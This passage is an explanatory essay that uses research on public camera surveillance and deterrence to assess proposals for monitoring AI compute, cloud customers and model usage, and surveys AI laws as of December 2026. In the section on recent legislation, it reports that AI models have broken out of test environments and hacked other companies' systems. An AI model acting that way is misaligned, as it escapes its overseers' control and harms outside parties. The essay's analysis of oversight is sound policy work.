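# What the evidence on camera surveillance implies for monitoring AI compute and usage

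## What do proposals to monitor AI compute and use assume?

Compute monitoring means tracking who holds or rents large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence, and what they use it for. Researchers and some governments want it because the most capable AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas or software. Related proposals would have cloud companies check who their customers are, or have AI companies examine what people ask their models to do. Like cameras in public places, these measures are supposed to put people off doing harm, let someone stop them, or at least help to catch them later.

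The proposals assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of compute, that someone can see that compute, and that being seen either changes what people do or triggers a response in time. Advocates argue for the first two assumptions in detail. They mostly take the third for granted, and it is the one that research on cameras can inform.

### Compute and training runs

The word "compute" covers both the hardware that runs AI systems and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. In laws on AI, these counts are written in powers of ten; 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

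A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the run adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Adding parameters or data increases the amount of arithmetic required. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need over 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would need a little under four months.

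Developers pay for all this because models tend to improve with scale. Under scaling laws, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute, parameters and data increase. Its performance on practical tasks also improves, but less predictably and sometimes in sudden jumps. According to the same article, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Answering one user's question takes far less compute than training, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can be far larger.

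### The case for watching compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, chips and skilled people. Once a dataset or an algorithm is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a chip.

Advocates of monitoring call compute *detectable* because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place, along with enough power and cooling to run them. The data centres that big cloud companies use for this probably draw more than 100 megawatts each, and by one estimate the advocates cite, only around 140 of that size existed in 2023. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and because two people cannot use the same processing power at the same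 moment. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory, which allows a law to set a numerical threshold. Advocates usually add that the supply chain is very narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. They also acknowledge that finding the building does not reveal which models are inside it, that most data centres also run work unrelated to AI, and that some narrow models may be dangerous without much compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months.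 If that continues, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models each year, so the article recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and updating it regularly.

### Who watches, and what they can see

In proposals to monitor chips and data centres, the watcher is a government or an international body. It can start from public information and satellite images, and it can require owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Sastry and colleagues also describe an international registry in which chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer. The watcher would then know roughly how many chips each owner has, and could audit the registry, hold someone liable for missing chips and refuse further sales. It would learn little about what the chips are used for, because most AI developers rent their chips and the registered owner is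 often a cloud company with many customers.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to fill that gap. Borrowed from banking, they would require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious ones. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a cloud company has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. These are probably enough to tell a large training run from the everyday use of a finished model, and to estimate the run's size. Without access to the customer's code and data, the company cannot check what went into the training or whether anyone tested the model for safety. It can report what it finds to the authorities or cut the customer off. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to AI companies that own their data centres, even though those companies would be monitoring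 themselves.

In usage monitoring, an AI provider examines what customers ask its models to do. Requests to a hosted chatbot go to the provider's servers, so the provider can inspect each request and reply, normally with automatic classifiers before any human looks. It can refuse to answer, close the account or tell the police. The provider can see far more of a customer's purpose than a cloud company can, but it can't monitor people who run a model elsewhere. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, those people may be most of the users. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding the computers that run a model is extremely difficult, because a single copy needs relatively little compute. The scheme of Heim and colleagues does not cover usage either, since its definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models.

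### Deterrence, interruption and investigation

Watching can reduce harm by three different routes, and arguments for monitoring often run them together.

Deterrence means that people hold back from an offence because they expect to be caught and punished. They have to know about the monitoring, believe it could catch them, and care about the penalty. Interruption means stopping an offence while it is under way, or before its harm is done. The offender need not know about the monitoring, but somebody has to notice the offence in time and have the power to act. Investigation means using records afterwards to help establish what happened and who did it. It cannot undo the harm, but it may stop a repeat offender, and it makes the threat of punishment more credible.

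A monitoring scheme can help investigators without interrupting or deterring misuse. Suppose an auditor checks a chip registry once a year and finds five thousand chips missing. Investigators can start with the last recorded holder. But if the chips were taken in February and the audit is in December, whoever took them may have already finished a training run, so the registry would not have interrupted it. A buyer in a country that will not prosecute also has little to fear.

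A cloud provider that announced strict identity checks but accepted any documents it received would be relying on deterrence alone. The announcement might scare some people off, but only until they learned that the checks weren't real. Anyone who signed up anyway under a false name would meet no obstacle and leave nothing useful to an investigator.

Usage monitoring can fail in the opposite way. If an automatic filter blocks a dangerous request but keeps no log, the user loses nothing by having asked and can rephrase the request or go to another provider, and nobody will be able to reconstruct the attempt later.

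Compute monitoring looks most promising as a way to interrupt forbidden activity, because compute is excludable, meaning that a provider can cut off a user's access. A cloud company that spots a forbidden training run can shut it down remotely, whereas a camera operator who spots a burglary has to send someone. Detectability is much less useful without this control, since a satellite image of a data centre doesn't let anyone stop what is running there.

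### What the proposals rely on

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists detecting non-compliance and "deterring parties from deliberate violations of agreements" among the functions of verification. It offers no evidence that verification would deter anyone. The brief also describes a scheme that depends on interruption. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check that notice before granting access to large-scale compute. Refusing access would stop even a developer who doesn't fear punishment, provided the developer has no other source of chips.

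Heim and colleagues are more specific about what each duty does. In their scheme, record keeping "enables post-incident attributions and forensics", which is investigation, and enforcement means restricting access, which is interruption. The case they summarise is that the scheme is feasible, because cloud companies already collect much of the data, and airlines and banks already have similar duties to identify people and turn some of them away. Those precedents show that a state can impose such duties on private firms, but not how much crime the duties prevent.

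Sastry and colleagues link monitoring to deterrence through legal penalties, which are possible only "if the legal system knows that the violation occurred". Whether the prospect of punishment would deter an AI company, let alone a state, is a separate empirical question. Sastry and colleagues call their policy ideas "brief and exploratory" and ask for more analysis before anyone relies on them.

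Politicians have lately emphasized interruption more. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" and civil penalties. She cites models that have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Such incidents are a reason to want emergency authority, but they don't show whether officials would learn of the next one soon enough to use it.

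### The law in December 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government before training the largest models, report large computing clusters and share the results of safety tests. It also told US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

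The European Union's AI Act, which is still in force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the EU rules, like the revoked US order, depend on compute figures that the companies report themselves. Neither set up an independent technical check that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

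California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (ZwillGen). Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is fifteen days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The law's official summary mentions civil penalties and whistleblower protection but no duty on cloud companies to identify customers (CalMatters, 2025, *SB 53*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), also presents the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, an aim outside the three routes. In its account, companies manage their own risks while the state checks their claims.

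Two more states have passed laws that are not yet in effect. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the law firm Davis Polk, will require developers to file disclosures and report safety incidents. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

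All the measures in Congress are still proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs is promoting, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A narrower bill from July, announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off. The White House has given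 frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The EU and California rules mostly rely on developers to report on themselves. Monitoring by others, whether of chips or of cloud customers, has largely not been put into practice, apart from export controls such as the US rule of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

### Why look at cameras

Compute monitoring is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on harm. California's law is less than a year old, and the disasters it is meant to prevent may be too rare to count. Cameras in public places are also meant to prevent harm, and they have been around long enough for researchers to test whether they do. Criminologists and economists have compared the change in crime after cameras went up with the change in similar places without cameras. Without this comparison, they could mistake a general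 fall in crime for an effect of the cameras.

Researchers have also documented that cameras fail when nobody is watching the screen, the recording is useless, or the offender does the same thing a few streets away. AI monitoring could fail in similar ways if an incident report sits unread, a customer record has a false name, or a training run uses rented chips in another country. Companies and governments are unlike street robbers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The camera studies can still show under which conditions surveillance worked or wasted money.

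## How much do cameras reduce crime, and where?

Public cameras reduce crime modestly on average, but the effect varies widely by place and offence. The largest review found an average fall of 13%, with much larger falls in car parks and no reliable effect in town centres or on violence. Economists who studied individual cities report falls of 20 to 25%, some of them in the kinds of places where the review found little effect. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure the effect and in what else the police did when the cameras went up.

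### How a camera evaluation works

*Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008) describes a typical comparison of areas with and without cameras, from Burnley, a town in northern England. In the year after the cameras were installed, crime fell by 28% in the town-centre police beats that had them and by 1% in the neighbouring beats. On those figures, the cameras cut crime by about 27%.

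To combine studies, reviewers turn each one into a single number, the relative effect size:

RES = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of crimes in the camera area before and after installation, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison area. A value of 1 means no effect. A value of 1.25 means that crime in the camera area ended up 20% lower than if it had followed the comparison area's trend, since 1/1.25 is 0.8. A meta-analysis averages these values and gives more weight to the more precise studies, which are usually those with more crimes. Crime counts vary more than they would by chance alone, so Welsh and Farrington nearly doubled the variance for a typical area before averaging.

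Much of the early camera research had no comparison area. Welsh and Farrington assessed 92 evaluations and rejected 48, mostly for that reason. Many of the rejected studies reported that crime fell after the cameras were installed.

### What can mislead an evaluator

The hardest problem in measuring the effect of cameras is that cities tend to install them where crime has recently risen. If the rise was a random spike, crime will fall again whatever the city does, and the cameras will appear to have caused the drop (an example of regression to the mean). If the rise had a lasting cause, crime may keep climbing after installation, and the cameras will look useless or even harmful. *Surveillance cameras and crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) stresses that the bias can run in either direction, so a reader can't correct for it by lowering every estimate a bit.

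Cameras can also change how much crime the police hear about. After Cambridge put 30 cameras in its city centre, recorded crime fell by 14% there and by 27% in a shopping area without cameras. By the formula above, the cameras raised recorded crime by 18%. But researchers also interviewed people in both areas, and the share who had been victims rose by three percentage points in each. The most likely explanation is that the cameras led the public to report more crimes, or the police to record more. Another British study, of several towns, found that cameras increased the violence recorded by police but reduced the violence recorded by hospital emergency departments. The researchers thought the police were learning of more fights and reaching them before anyone was badly hurt.

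A council that buys cameras may also fix the lights, put up a fence or hire guards at the same time, and researchers cannot tell from a count of crimes how much effect each measure had.

Results also depend on smaller choices in study design. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes a study of police roadblocks in Buffalo, New York, that used plate-reading cameras. A simple comparison showed that violent crime fell at those locations, but when the researchers adjusted for seasonal patterns, they found that it had risen. Evaluators must also decide how far a camera's influence reaches. In *A Longitudinal Quasi-Experimental Study of Violence and Disorder Impacts*, Ratcliffe and Groff object to the common practice of drawing a circle of fixed radius around each camera instead of mapping the area in its view. According to CrimeSolutions,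 the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, one evaluation in Newark, New Jersey, used a radius of 582 feet and a later one used 423 feet, which covers about half the area.

### The 2019 review

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) averaged the results of 76 evaluations from four decades of research. Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention commissioned and published an earlier version, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2018). Studies qualified if cameras were the main measure, crimes were counted before and after installation in both a camera area and a comparison area without cameras, and each area had at least 20 crimes beforehand. Of the 76 evaluations, 34 covered British schemes and 24 covered American ones. Researchers followed the schemes for 17 months on average.

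Overall, crime fell by 13% in places with cameras relative to places without. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a guide that the professional body for police in England and Wales has since updated, sets out the results by setting:

- **Car parks:** crime fell by 37% across eight studies, and five of the eight found a statistically significant fall, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.
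- **Residential areas:** crime fell by 12% across 16 studies, five of them significant.
- **Town and city centres:** 33 studies, by far the largest group, showed no significant effect overall. Seven found that crime fell and three that it rose.
- **Housing complexes:** two of ten studies found a significant fall.
- **Public transport:** none of the four studies found a significant effect, but four is too few to settle much.

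The next table gives results by crime type and by what came with the cameras. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) lists the relative effect sizes and confidence intervals, which are shown here as percentage changes. A minus sign means less crime.

| Group | Studies | Change in crime | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 76 | −13% | −18% to −7% |
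| Car parks | 8 | −37% | −58% to −5% |
| Drug offences | 6 | −20% | −35% to −1% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% | −25% to −2% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% | −24% to −2% |
| Violent crime | 29 | −5% | −14% to +5% |
| Disorder | 6 | +1% | −14% to +18% |
| Cameras alone | 36 | −8% | −15% to +1% |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | −7% | −15% to +2% |
| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | −34% | −47% to −18% |

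The confidence intervals are wide. The one for car parks ranges from almost no effect to a fall of more than half. The drug crime result is based on six studies and is barely statistically significant. The violent crime estimate is more informative because it is based on 29 studies, which make a large average fall unlikely.

The 13% figure is less solid than its frequent citation suggests. Gaffney and colleagues converted the same average effect size into a percentage with a different formula and got 10%. They rated the review "low" on a standard quality checklist, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each study, though they still considered it the best evidence available. They also report that chance does not explain about 86% of the variation between the studies. The schemes had different effects, so 13% is an average over some that worked well, many that did little and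 a few that seem to have backfired.

### Did the cameras cause the fall in car parks?

Advocates of cameras like the car-park result best. In 2008 Welsh and Farrington estimated from six British schemes that cameras reduced crime in car parks by 51%, but adding two more studies lowered the estimate to 37%.

All six of the early schemes combined cameras with other measures. In Coventry, the operators also improved the lighting, repainted and put up fences. In Hartlepool, they also brought in security staff and changed how drivers paid. Over two years, car thefts in Hartlepool fell by 59% in the car parks with cameras and by 16% in the others, but the advantage faded, and the evaluator suspected that some thieves had moved to car parks without cameras. In the London borough of Sutton, vehicle crime fell by 57% where there were cameras, but it also fell by 36% to 40% in the comparison areas.

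Across the whole 2019 review, schemes that combined cameras with several other measures cut crime by 34%. The estimate for cameras alone is an 8% fall, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Cameras alone may well have a small effect that 36 studies could not establish, so the other measures, such as lighting and guards, were not necessarily responsible for the whole 34% reduction.

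The comparison between packages and cameras alone is hard to interpret because 12 of the 14 schemes with several other measures were British, and Britain showed a larger average effect than other countries. None of the British schemes left the cameras unwatched, either. A British car park with guards, new lights and an operator at the screens therefore counts towards four of the review's favourable findings, on country, setting, added measures and live monitoring, and we can't tell from the averages which of the four mattered.

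Better evidence comes from a randomised trial, summarised by Alexandrie, of 100 commuter parking facilities in the Washington DC area. Some received a mix of live and dummy cameras, and the rest received none. Researchers found no significant change in car theft, theft from cars or any other crime they measured. Alexandrie offers two possible explanations. One is that nobody was watching these cameras and sending patrols, whereas operators did so in most of the earlier schemes. The other is that the earlier evaluations overestimated the effect.

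Better lighting can reduce crime without cameras. *Long-term evidence from a randomized experiment in street lighting* follows up a trial in which new lights in New York public housing reduced serious night-time crime by 36% over six months. Housing developments differ from car parks, but a reduction that large makes it hard to attribute the whole 37% to cameras. A 2007 evaluation of English schemes points the same way. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, it found that cameras reduced crime only in car parks and worked particularly well alongside improved lighting.

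### Natural experiments in Stockholm and Montevideo

Economists have mostly focused on the placement problem. They look for natural experiments, in which the date or location of a camera depended on something unrelated to crime, such as permit delays. Places that happened to get cameras early can then be compared fairly with places that got them late. Alexandrie found five studies of this kind and two randomised trials.

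Stockholm's underground is the best-known case. Each station needed a permit for its cameras, and some permits took longer than others, so stations got cameras at different times. Across all 100 stations, total crime did not change significantly. At stations in the city centre it fell by 25%, with pickpocketing down 23% and robbery down 60%, although the last two results were significant in only some versions of the statistical model. Assaults and drug offences did not change significantly even there. Later writers often quote the 25% without mentioning that there was no significant change across the whole system. The economist Mikael Priks, who conducted the study, suggested that the results differed because guards and police could reach the central stations quickly but not the suburban ones.

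In Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, police officers watch the cameras continuously and send a patrol when they see a crime. Munyo and Rossi (2018), in *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, split the city into 10,868 street segments, of which 277 had cameras by the end of 2014. They then compared the camera streets with three different groups:

- Against streets that would get cameras later, crime fell by 19%.
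- Against every other street in the city, it fell by 30%.
- Against districts outside Montevideo, theft and robbery fell by 20%.

Munyo and Rossi settle on about 20%. That is lower than the 28% in an earlier draft, the one that Alexandrie reviewed.

Munyo and Rossi checked this result against assaults and domestic violence, which in Montevideo mostly happen indoors, out of the cameras' sight. The cameras had no effect on these crimes. If people had generally become more or less willing to report crime, those figures would probably have changed too. However, the check does not separate the effect of the cameras from that of the police, because the city sent continuous patrols to the camera areas at the same time, and patrols also work mainly outdoors. Munyo and Rossi acknowledge this and describe their estimate as the joint effect of cameras and extra officers.

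Among the other studies in Alexandrie's review, one in Medellín, Colombia, found a 24% fall in total crime, and one in San Francisco found about 30% less property crime at 19 street sites. In Swedish football stadiums, spectators threw objects onto the pitch about two-thirds less often. A trial in American shops found 73% fewer thefts of razor blades, but staff miscounted stock, which may explain the size of the effect. None of the studies found a fall in violent crime as a whole, which is consistent with the 2019 review.

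### Why the two literatures disagree

The two bodies of research reach nearly opposite conclusions about where cameras work. The 2019 review found that cameras worked best in car parks and had no reliable effect in town centres or on public transport. The studies Alexandrie reviewed found large falls in crime on city streets and at central stations, but no effect in car parks.

Economists tend to blame weak study designs. If British towns put cameras where crime was rising over the long term, the older studies would underestimate the cameras' effect there. If car-park operators installed cameras in response to temporary spikes in theft, the same methods would overestimate the effect. Both could be true, but weak designs can't be the whole explanation, because the Washington trial and the Stockholm study used strong designs and found no effect in commuter car parks or suburban stations.

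A quick police response seems to explain more about where cameras reduce crime than active monitoring does. Police in Montevideo put their average response time at about five minutes. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms where staff who saw a crime happening could only call the emergency number, and their calls got no priority. Most British schemes still counted as actively monitored because someone was watching the screens.

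The two literatures also count crime over different areas. Munyo and Rossi counted it on the street segment that a camera covers. Many town-centre evaluations counted it across whole police beats, including places no camera could see, which dilutes any effect. In the British housing schemes, cameras covered between 9% and 87% of the estate. The technology also differs, since most of the older British systems were analogue and the newer ones record sharper digital images.

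Alexandrie draws on only seven studies, and the 24 to 28% reduction in total crime it reports covers only the streets and central stations where cameras reduced crime. The average across all the places in those studies would be lower.

### Newer evidence from Newark, China and American plate readers

Few evaluations last long enough to show whether an effect persists. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025), in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, followed Newark's cameras for 11 years. They compared the camera areas with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without cameras whose combined earlier crime matched that of the camera areas. Only car theft fell significantly, and only in the third and fourth years. Its fall in the first two years was close to significant (p = 0.08), and the effect had faded by the final years.

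The researchers interpret this as a "sleeper effect", meaning that offenders needed time to learn about the cameras. They may be right, but they tested several types of crime over several periods, and with that many tests one significant result could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that a large city scheme can run for a decade without much measurable benefit than it is of a delayed effect.

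Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied a far larger build-up of cameras, in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. To get round the placement problem, they relied on the tendency of cities with a camera manufacturer nearby to install more cameras. Crime, especially crime in public view, fell faster in cities with denser camera networks. The method assumes that a local camera industry affects crime only through the number of cameras, which is debatable because a city with a thriving electronics industry may also differ in jobs and incomes. The study compares trends across whole cities, so its result is hard to relate to a percentage fall on a single street.

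Ma and colleagues estimate that preventing one crime cost about $6,373. Munyo and Rossi estimate $830 for Montevideo. Both are rough calculations, and Munyo and Rossi assume that the entire programme, including officers, cost only $350,000.

The newest large study concerns fixed cameras that read licence plates and alert police to stolen cars. Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams compared 216 US law enforcement agencies that had switched on such cameras with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. They report in City Journal that car theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group in the year after activation. Other property crime did not fall as much, which suggests that the cameras, or something else aimed at car theft, caused the drop.

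Something other than the plate readers may explain these results. Police were already solving more car thefts in the months before the recorded activation date, and the authors acknowledge that departments often buy plate readers as part of a wider push against car theft. Two older randomised trials of readers mounted on patrol cars found no fall in thefts.

Flock Safety, a camera vendor, supplied the installation dates and now promotes the study on its website. This is less of a concern because the crime figures came from the FBI and activation dates are hard to falsify. Flock's customers may still differ from other police forces in ways that a comparison group doesn't capture. On the other hand, an 11% fall in crime across a whole jurisdiction would be a larger effect than an 11% fall on the streets in view of a camera, since most of the jurisdiction has no camera coverage.

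### What size of effect to expect

A reasonable central guess is that an ordinary public camera scheme reduces the crimes it covers by about 10%, with most schemes between no effect and 25%. This is slightly below the review's 13% average, which was raised by schemes that also used lights, guards or fences, and close to the 8% estimate for cameras alone. It is not lower because cameras also bring some extra crimes into police records, which hides part of any real fall.

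The upper end of the range applies to theft and robbery in busy places where officers watch the cameras and can arrive within minutes. Stockholm's central stations and Montevideo are both examples, though the Montevideo figure includes the effect of more patrols. A camera that nobody watches, used without other measures, probably has an effect near zero. For violent crime, the best estimate is a fall of about 5%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

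These figures mostly cover the first year or two after installation. The main evidence on later effects comes from Newark, where the one clear benefit did not last.

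## Why does being watched stop some offenders and not others?

Cameras mostly deter people who think about an offence beforehand and expect someone to act on the footage. Many thieves do both, but people who lose their temper outside a bar usually do neither, which would explain why cameras have so little effect on violence on average. Offenders can also be wrong about whether anyone will act. In Medellín, crime fell near new cameras even though the city hired no extra staff to watch them.

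### When does an offence pay?

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that criminals want much the same things as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. In its simplest form, the model says that an offence pays if

B > p × S

Here *B* is the gain from the offence and *S* is the penalty, both measured in money. The offender's estimate of the chance of being caught and punished is *p*, which may be higher or lower than the real chance.

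Suppose a company could gain $50 million from an illegal training run, and the penalty is $200 million. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being penalized, its expected penalty is $20 million, which is less than the gain. A company that cares only about the average outcome would be deterred only if it put that chance above 25%. A penalty of $1 billion would lower the threshold to 5%.

The formula assumes that the company keeps its $50 million even if the authorities catch it. If they stop the run before it produces anything, the company loses the gain and also pays the penalty, so the threshold falls to 20% (50 divided by 250). Interruption therefore adds slightly to deterrence in this example.

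Not every offender who is caught is punished, so Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, split *p* into the chance of being caught and the chance of being punished once caught. If inspectors would catch 40% of forbidden runs but only half of those cases led to a penalty, *p* would be 20% and the run would be profitable again. Their model also includes costs unrelated to the law, such as shame or a victim who fights back, and a minimum profit below which the offender won't bother. If these costs and the minimum profit added up to $20 million for the company, a perceived risk of 15% would be enough to deter it.

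### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the risk of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. That would make heavy penalties very attractive to governments, because catching more people costs money, while writing a larger fine into the law costs almost nothing. But judges and criminologists have long thought that offenders respond more to the risk than to the penalty.

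Becker showed that, in his model, raising the chance of being caught deters offenders more than raising the fine by the same proportion only if they like taking risks. A 5% chance of losing $1 billion and a 25% chance of losing $200 million cost the same on average. Someone who likes risk prefers the first, because he is more likely to lose nothing. A government that cut inspections and raised fines to compensate would therefore see more offences from people who like risk and fewer from cautious people.

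The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, gives a different explanation. An arrest can cost people their job and the respect of their family, whatever a court decides later. Those losses depend on getting caught and hardly at all on the length of the sentence. Adding years to a sentence that is already long also seems to make little difference:

- In Florida, penalties rise sharply at age 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that birthday.
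- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests, by about 20%, among people who risked 25 years or more for another serious offence. The cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit.

The evidence that police presence deters crime is much stronger. When terror alerts brought more officers to the Mall in Washington DC, crime there fell. In September 1944, German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on whether officers are on the street, changed less.

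Nagin concludes that nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of apprehension, and very little concerns the chance of conviction or prison afterwards. The finding is often stated too broadly, as in the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Some penalty is also necessary, since certain detection with no consequence would make *p* × *S* zero and deter nobody. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the threat of imminent jail made many of them pay, even though the jail term would have been short.

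### Preventing an offence or solving it

Nagin distinguishes two ways police can affect an offender's calculation. An officer who stands outside a jeweller's acts as a *sentinel*. A thief who sees the officer expects the robbery to fail, so there is no gain to weigh against the penalty. An officer who tracks down a thief a week after a robbery acts as an *apprehension agent*, and the arrest can only discourage later robberies.

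Nagin thinks policing deters crime mostly through officers acting as sentinels, rather than through officers catching offenders. In one randomised experiment, police doubled their patrols at some high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with other such spots. There is little evidence that the catching role deters crime. Researchers who studied fast responses to emergency calls found no sign that speed helped police catch more offenders, probably because most people call well after the offender has left.

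A camera monitored live can remove that delay, since the operator sees the offence as it starts. If police then arrive quickly, the camera works somewhat like a sentinel. If nobody looks at the footage until a victim complains, the camera can help only an apprehension agent.

This also makes arrests a poor measure of deterrence. A jeweller's with a guard at the door may have no robberies and so no arrests, although a robber there would run a very high risk of being caught. Nagin and colleagues reject the share of crimes solved as a measure of how well police deter crime, because it covers only the opportunities that offenders thought safe enough to take.

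### Live monitoring and passive recording

The 2019 review allows a rough comparison between live monitoring, in which someone watches the screens and can respond, and passive recording, in which people check the footage only after something has happened. The College of Policing reports that crime fell by 15% under schemes with live monitoring, while passive schemes had no statistically significant effect.

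Nagin's argument predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for the argument. Cities did not choose at random which cameras to watch, and other measures often accompanied live monitoring, as in the British car parks. The lack of a significant effect for passive schemes also doesn't prove that they have no effect.

*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014) cites a study in which most of the prisoners interviewed did not regard cameras as a serious threat. They worried more about whether police were nearby and able to respond. Prisoners who had been caught or convicted through camera footage were more likely to think that cameras made offending riskier.

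Having an operator watch the cameras may still achieve very little. In Newark, operators reported about 27 incidents a week during the system's first 19 weeks, and police acted on nine or ten. After the system grew to 146 cameras, watched by two operators on each shift, they reported about two a week and police acted on roughly one. Each report went into the same queue as ordinary emergency calls. Some operators stopped reporting what they saw, and one explained that suspects would be "long gone" by the time a car arrived.

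CrimeSolutions rates this ordinary monitored scheme "ineffective". A review would still count it as live monitoring, so the 15% average probably understates what cameras can do when someone responds.

### The Newark patrol trial

Piza and colleagues tested that idea with the Newark police in the summer of 2011. They grouped 64 cameras into 38 areas and paired areas with similar numbers of calls about violence, disorder and drugs. They then randomly chose one area in each of the 19 pairs to get the new treatment and left the other as it was.

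An additional operator watched only the cameras in the treated areas. Two patrol cars responded only to that operator, who radioed them directly instead of going through the dispatch queue. The scheme ran Wednesday to Saturday, 8 pm to midnight, for 11 weeks. The cars were unmarked so that any effect would come from the response to the cameras and not from the sight of more police.

The operators reported 74 incidents, and police acted on 64 of them, making 39 arrests. Police had acted on only four in the same areas and season a year earlier. The table shows how calls to the police changed in the treated areas relative to the other areas. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

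| Type of call | Patrol hours only | Whole days with patrols | All 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | −48%* | −40%* | −22% |
| Disorder | −49%* | −33% | −41%* |
| Drugs | −6% | −27% | −12% |

These are large effects for one operator and two cars, but the counts behind them are small. During patrol hours, violent incidents fell from 40 to 25 in the treated areas and rose from 21 to 34 in the others. The treated areas happened to start with almost twice as many, so part of the change may be both groups returning to their usual levels. The statistical model adjusts for the earlier counts, which should remove some of this problem. The researchers also calculated that the trial had only about a 70% chance of detecting even a large effect, and the effects found in trials that small tend to be overestimates.

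The result for drugs is odd, because 55 of the 74 reports were about drugs. Piza and colleagues suggest that police who broke up drug deals prevented some of the fights and disorder around them without reducing the trade itself. If so, much of the benefit came from police interrupting deals, which could work even if the people involved didn't know about the scheme.

The benefit did not clearly last after the patrols ended. Relative to the year before, violence over the next 11 weeks was 2% lower in the areas that had received the patrols than in the others, and disorder was 18% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

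### More cameras, no more watchers

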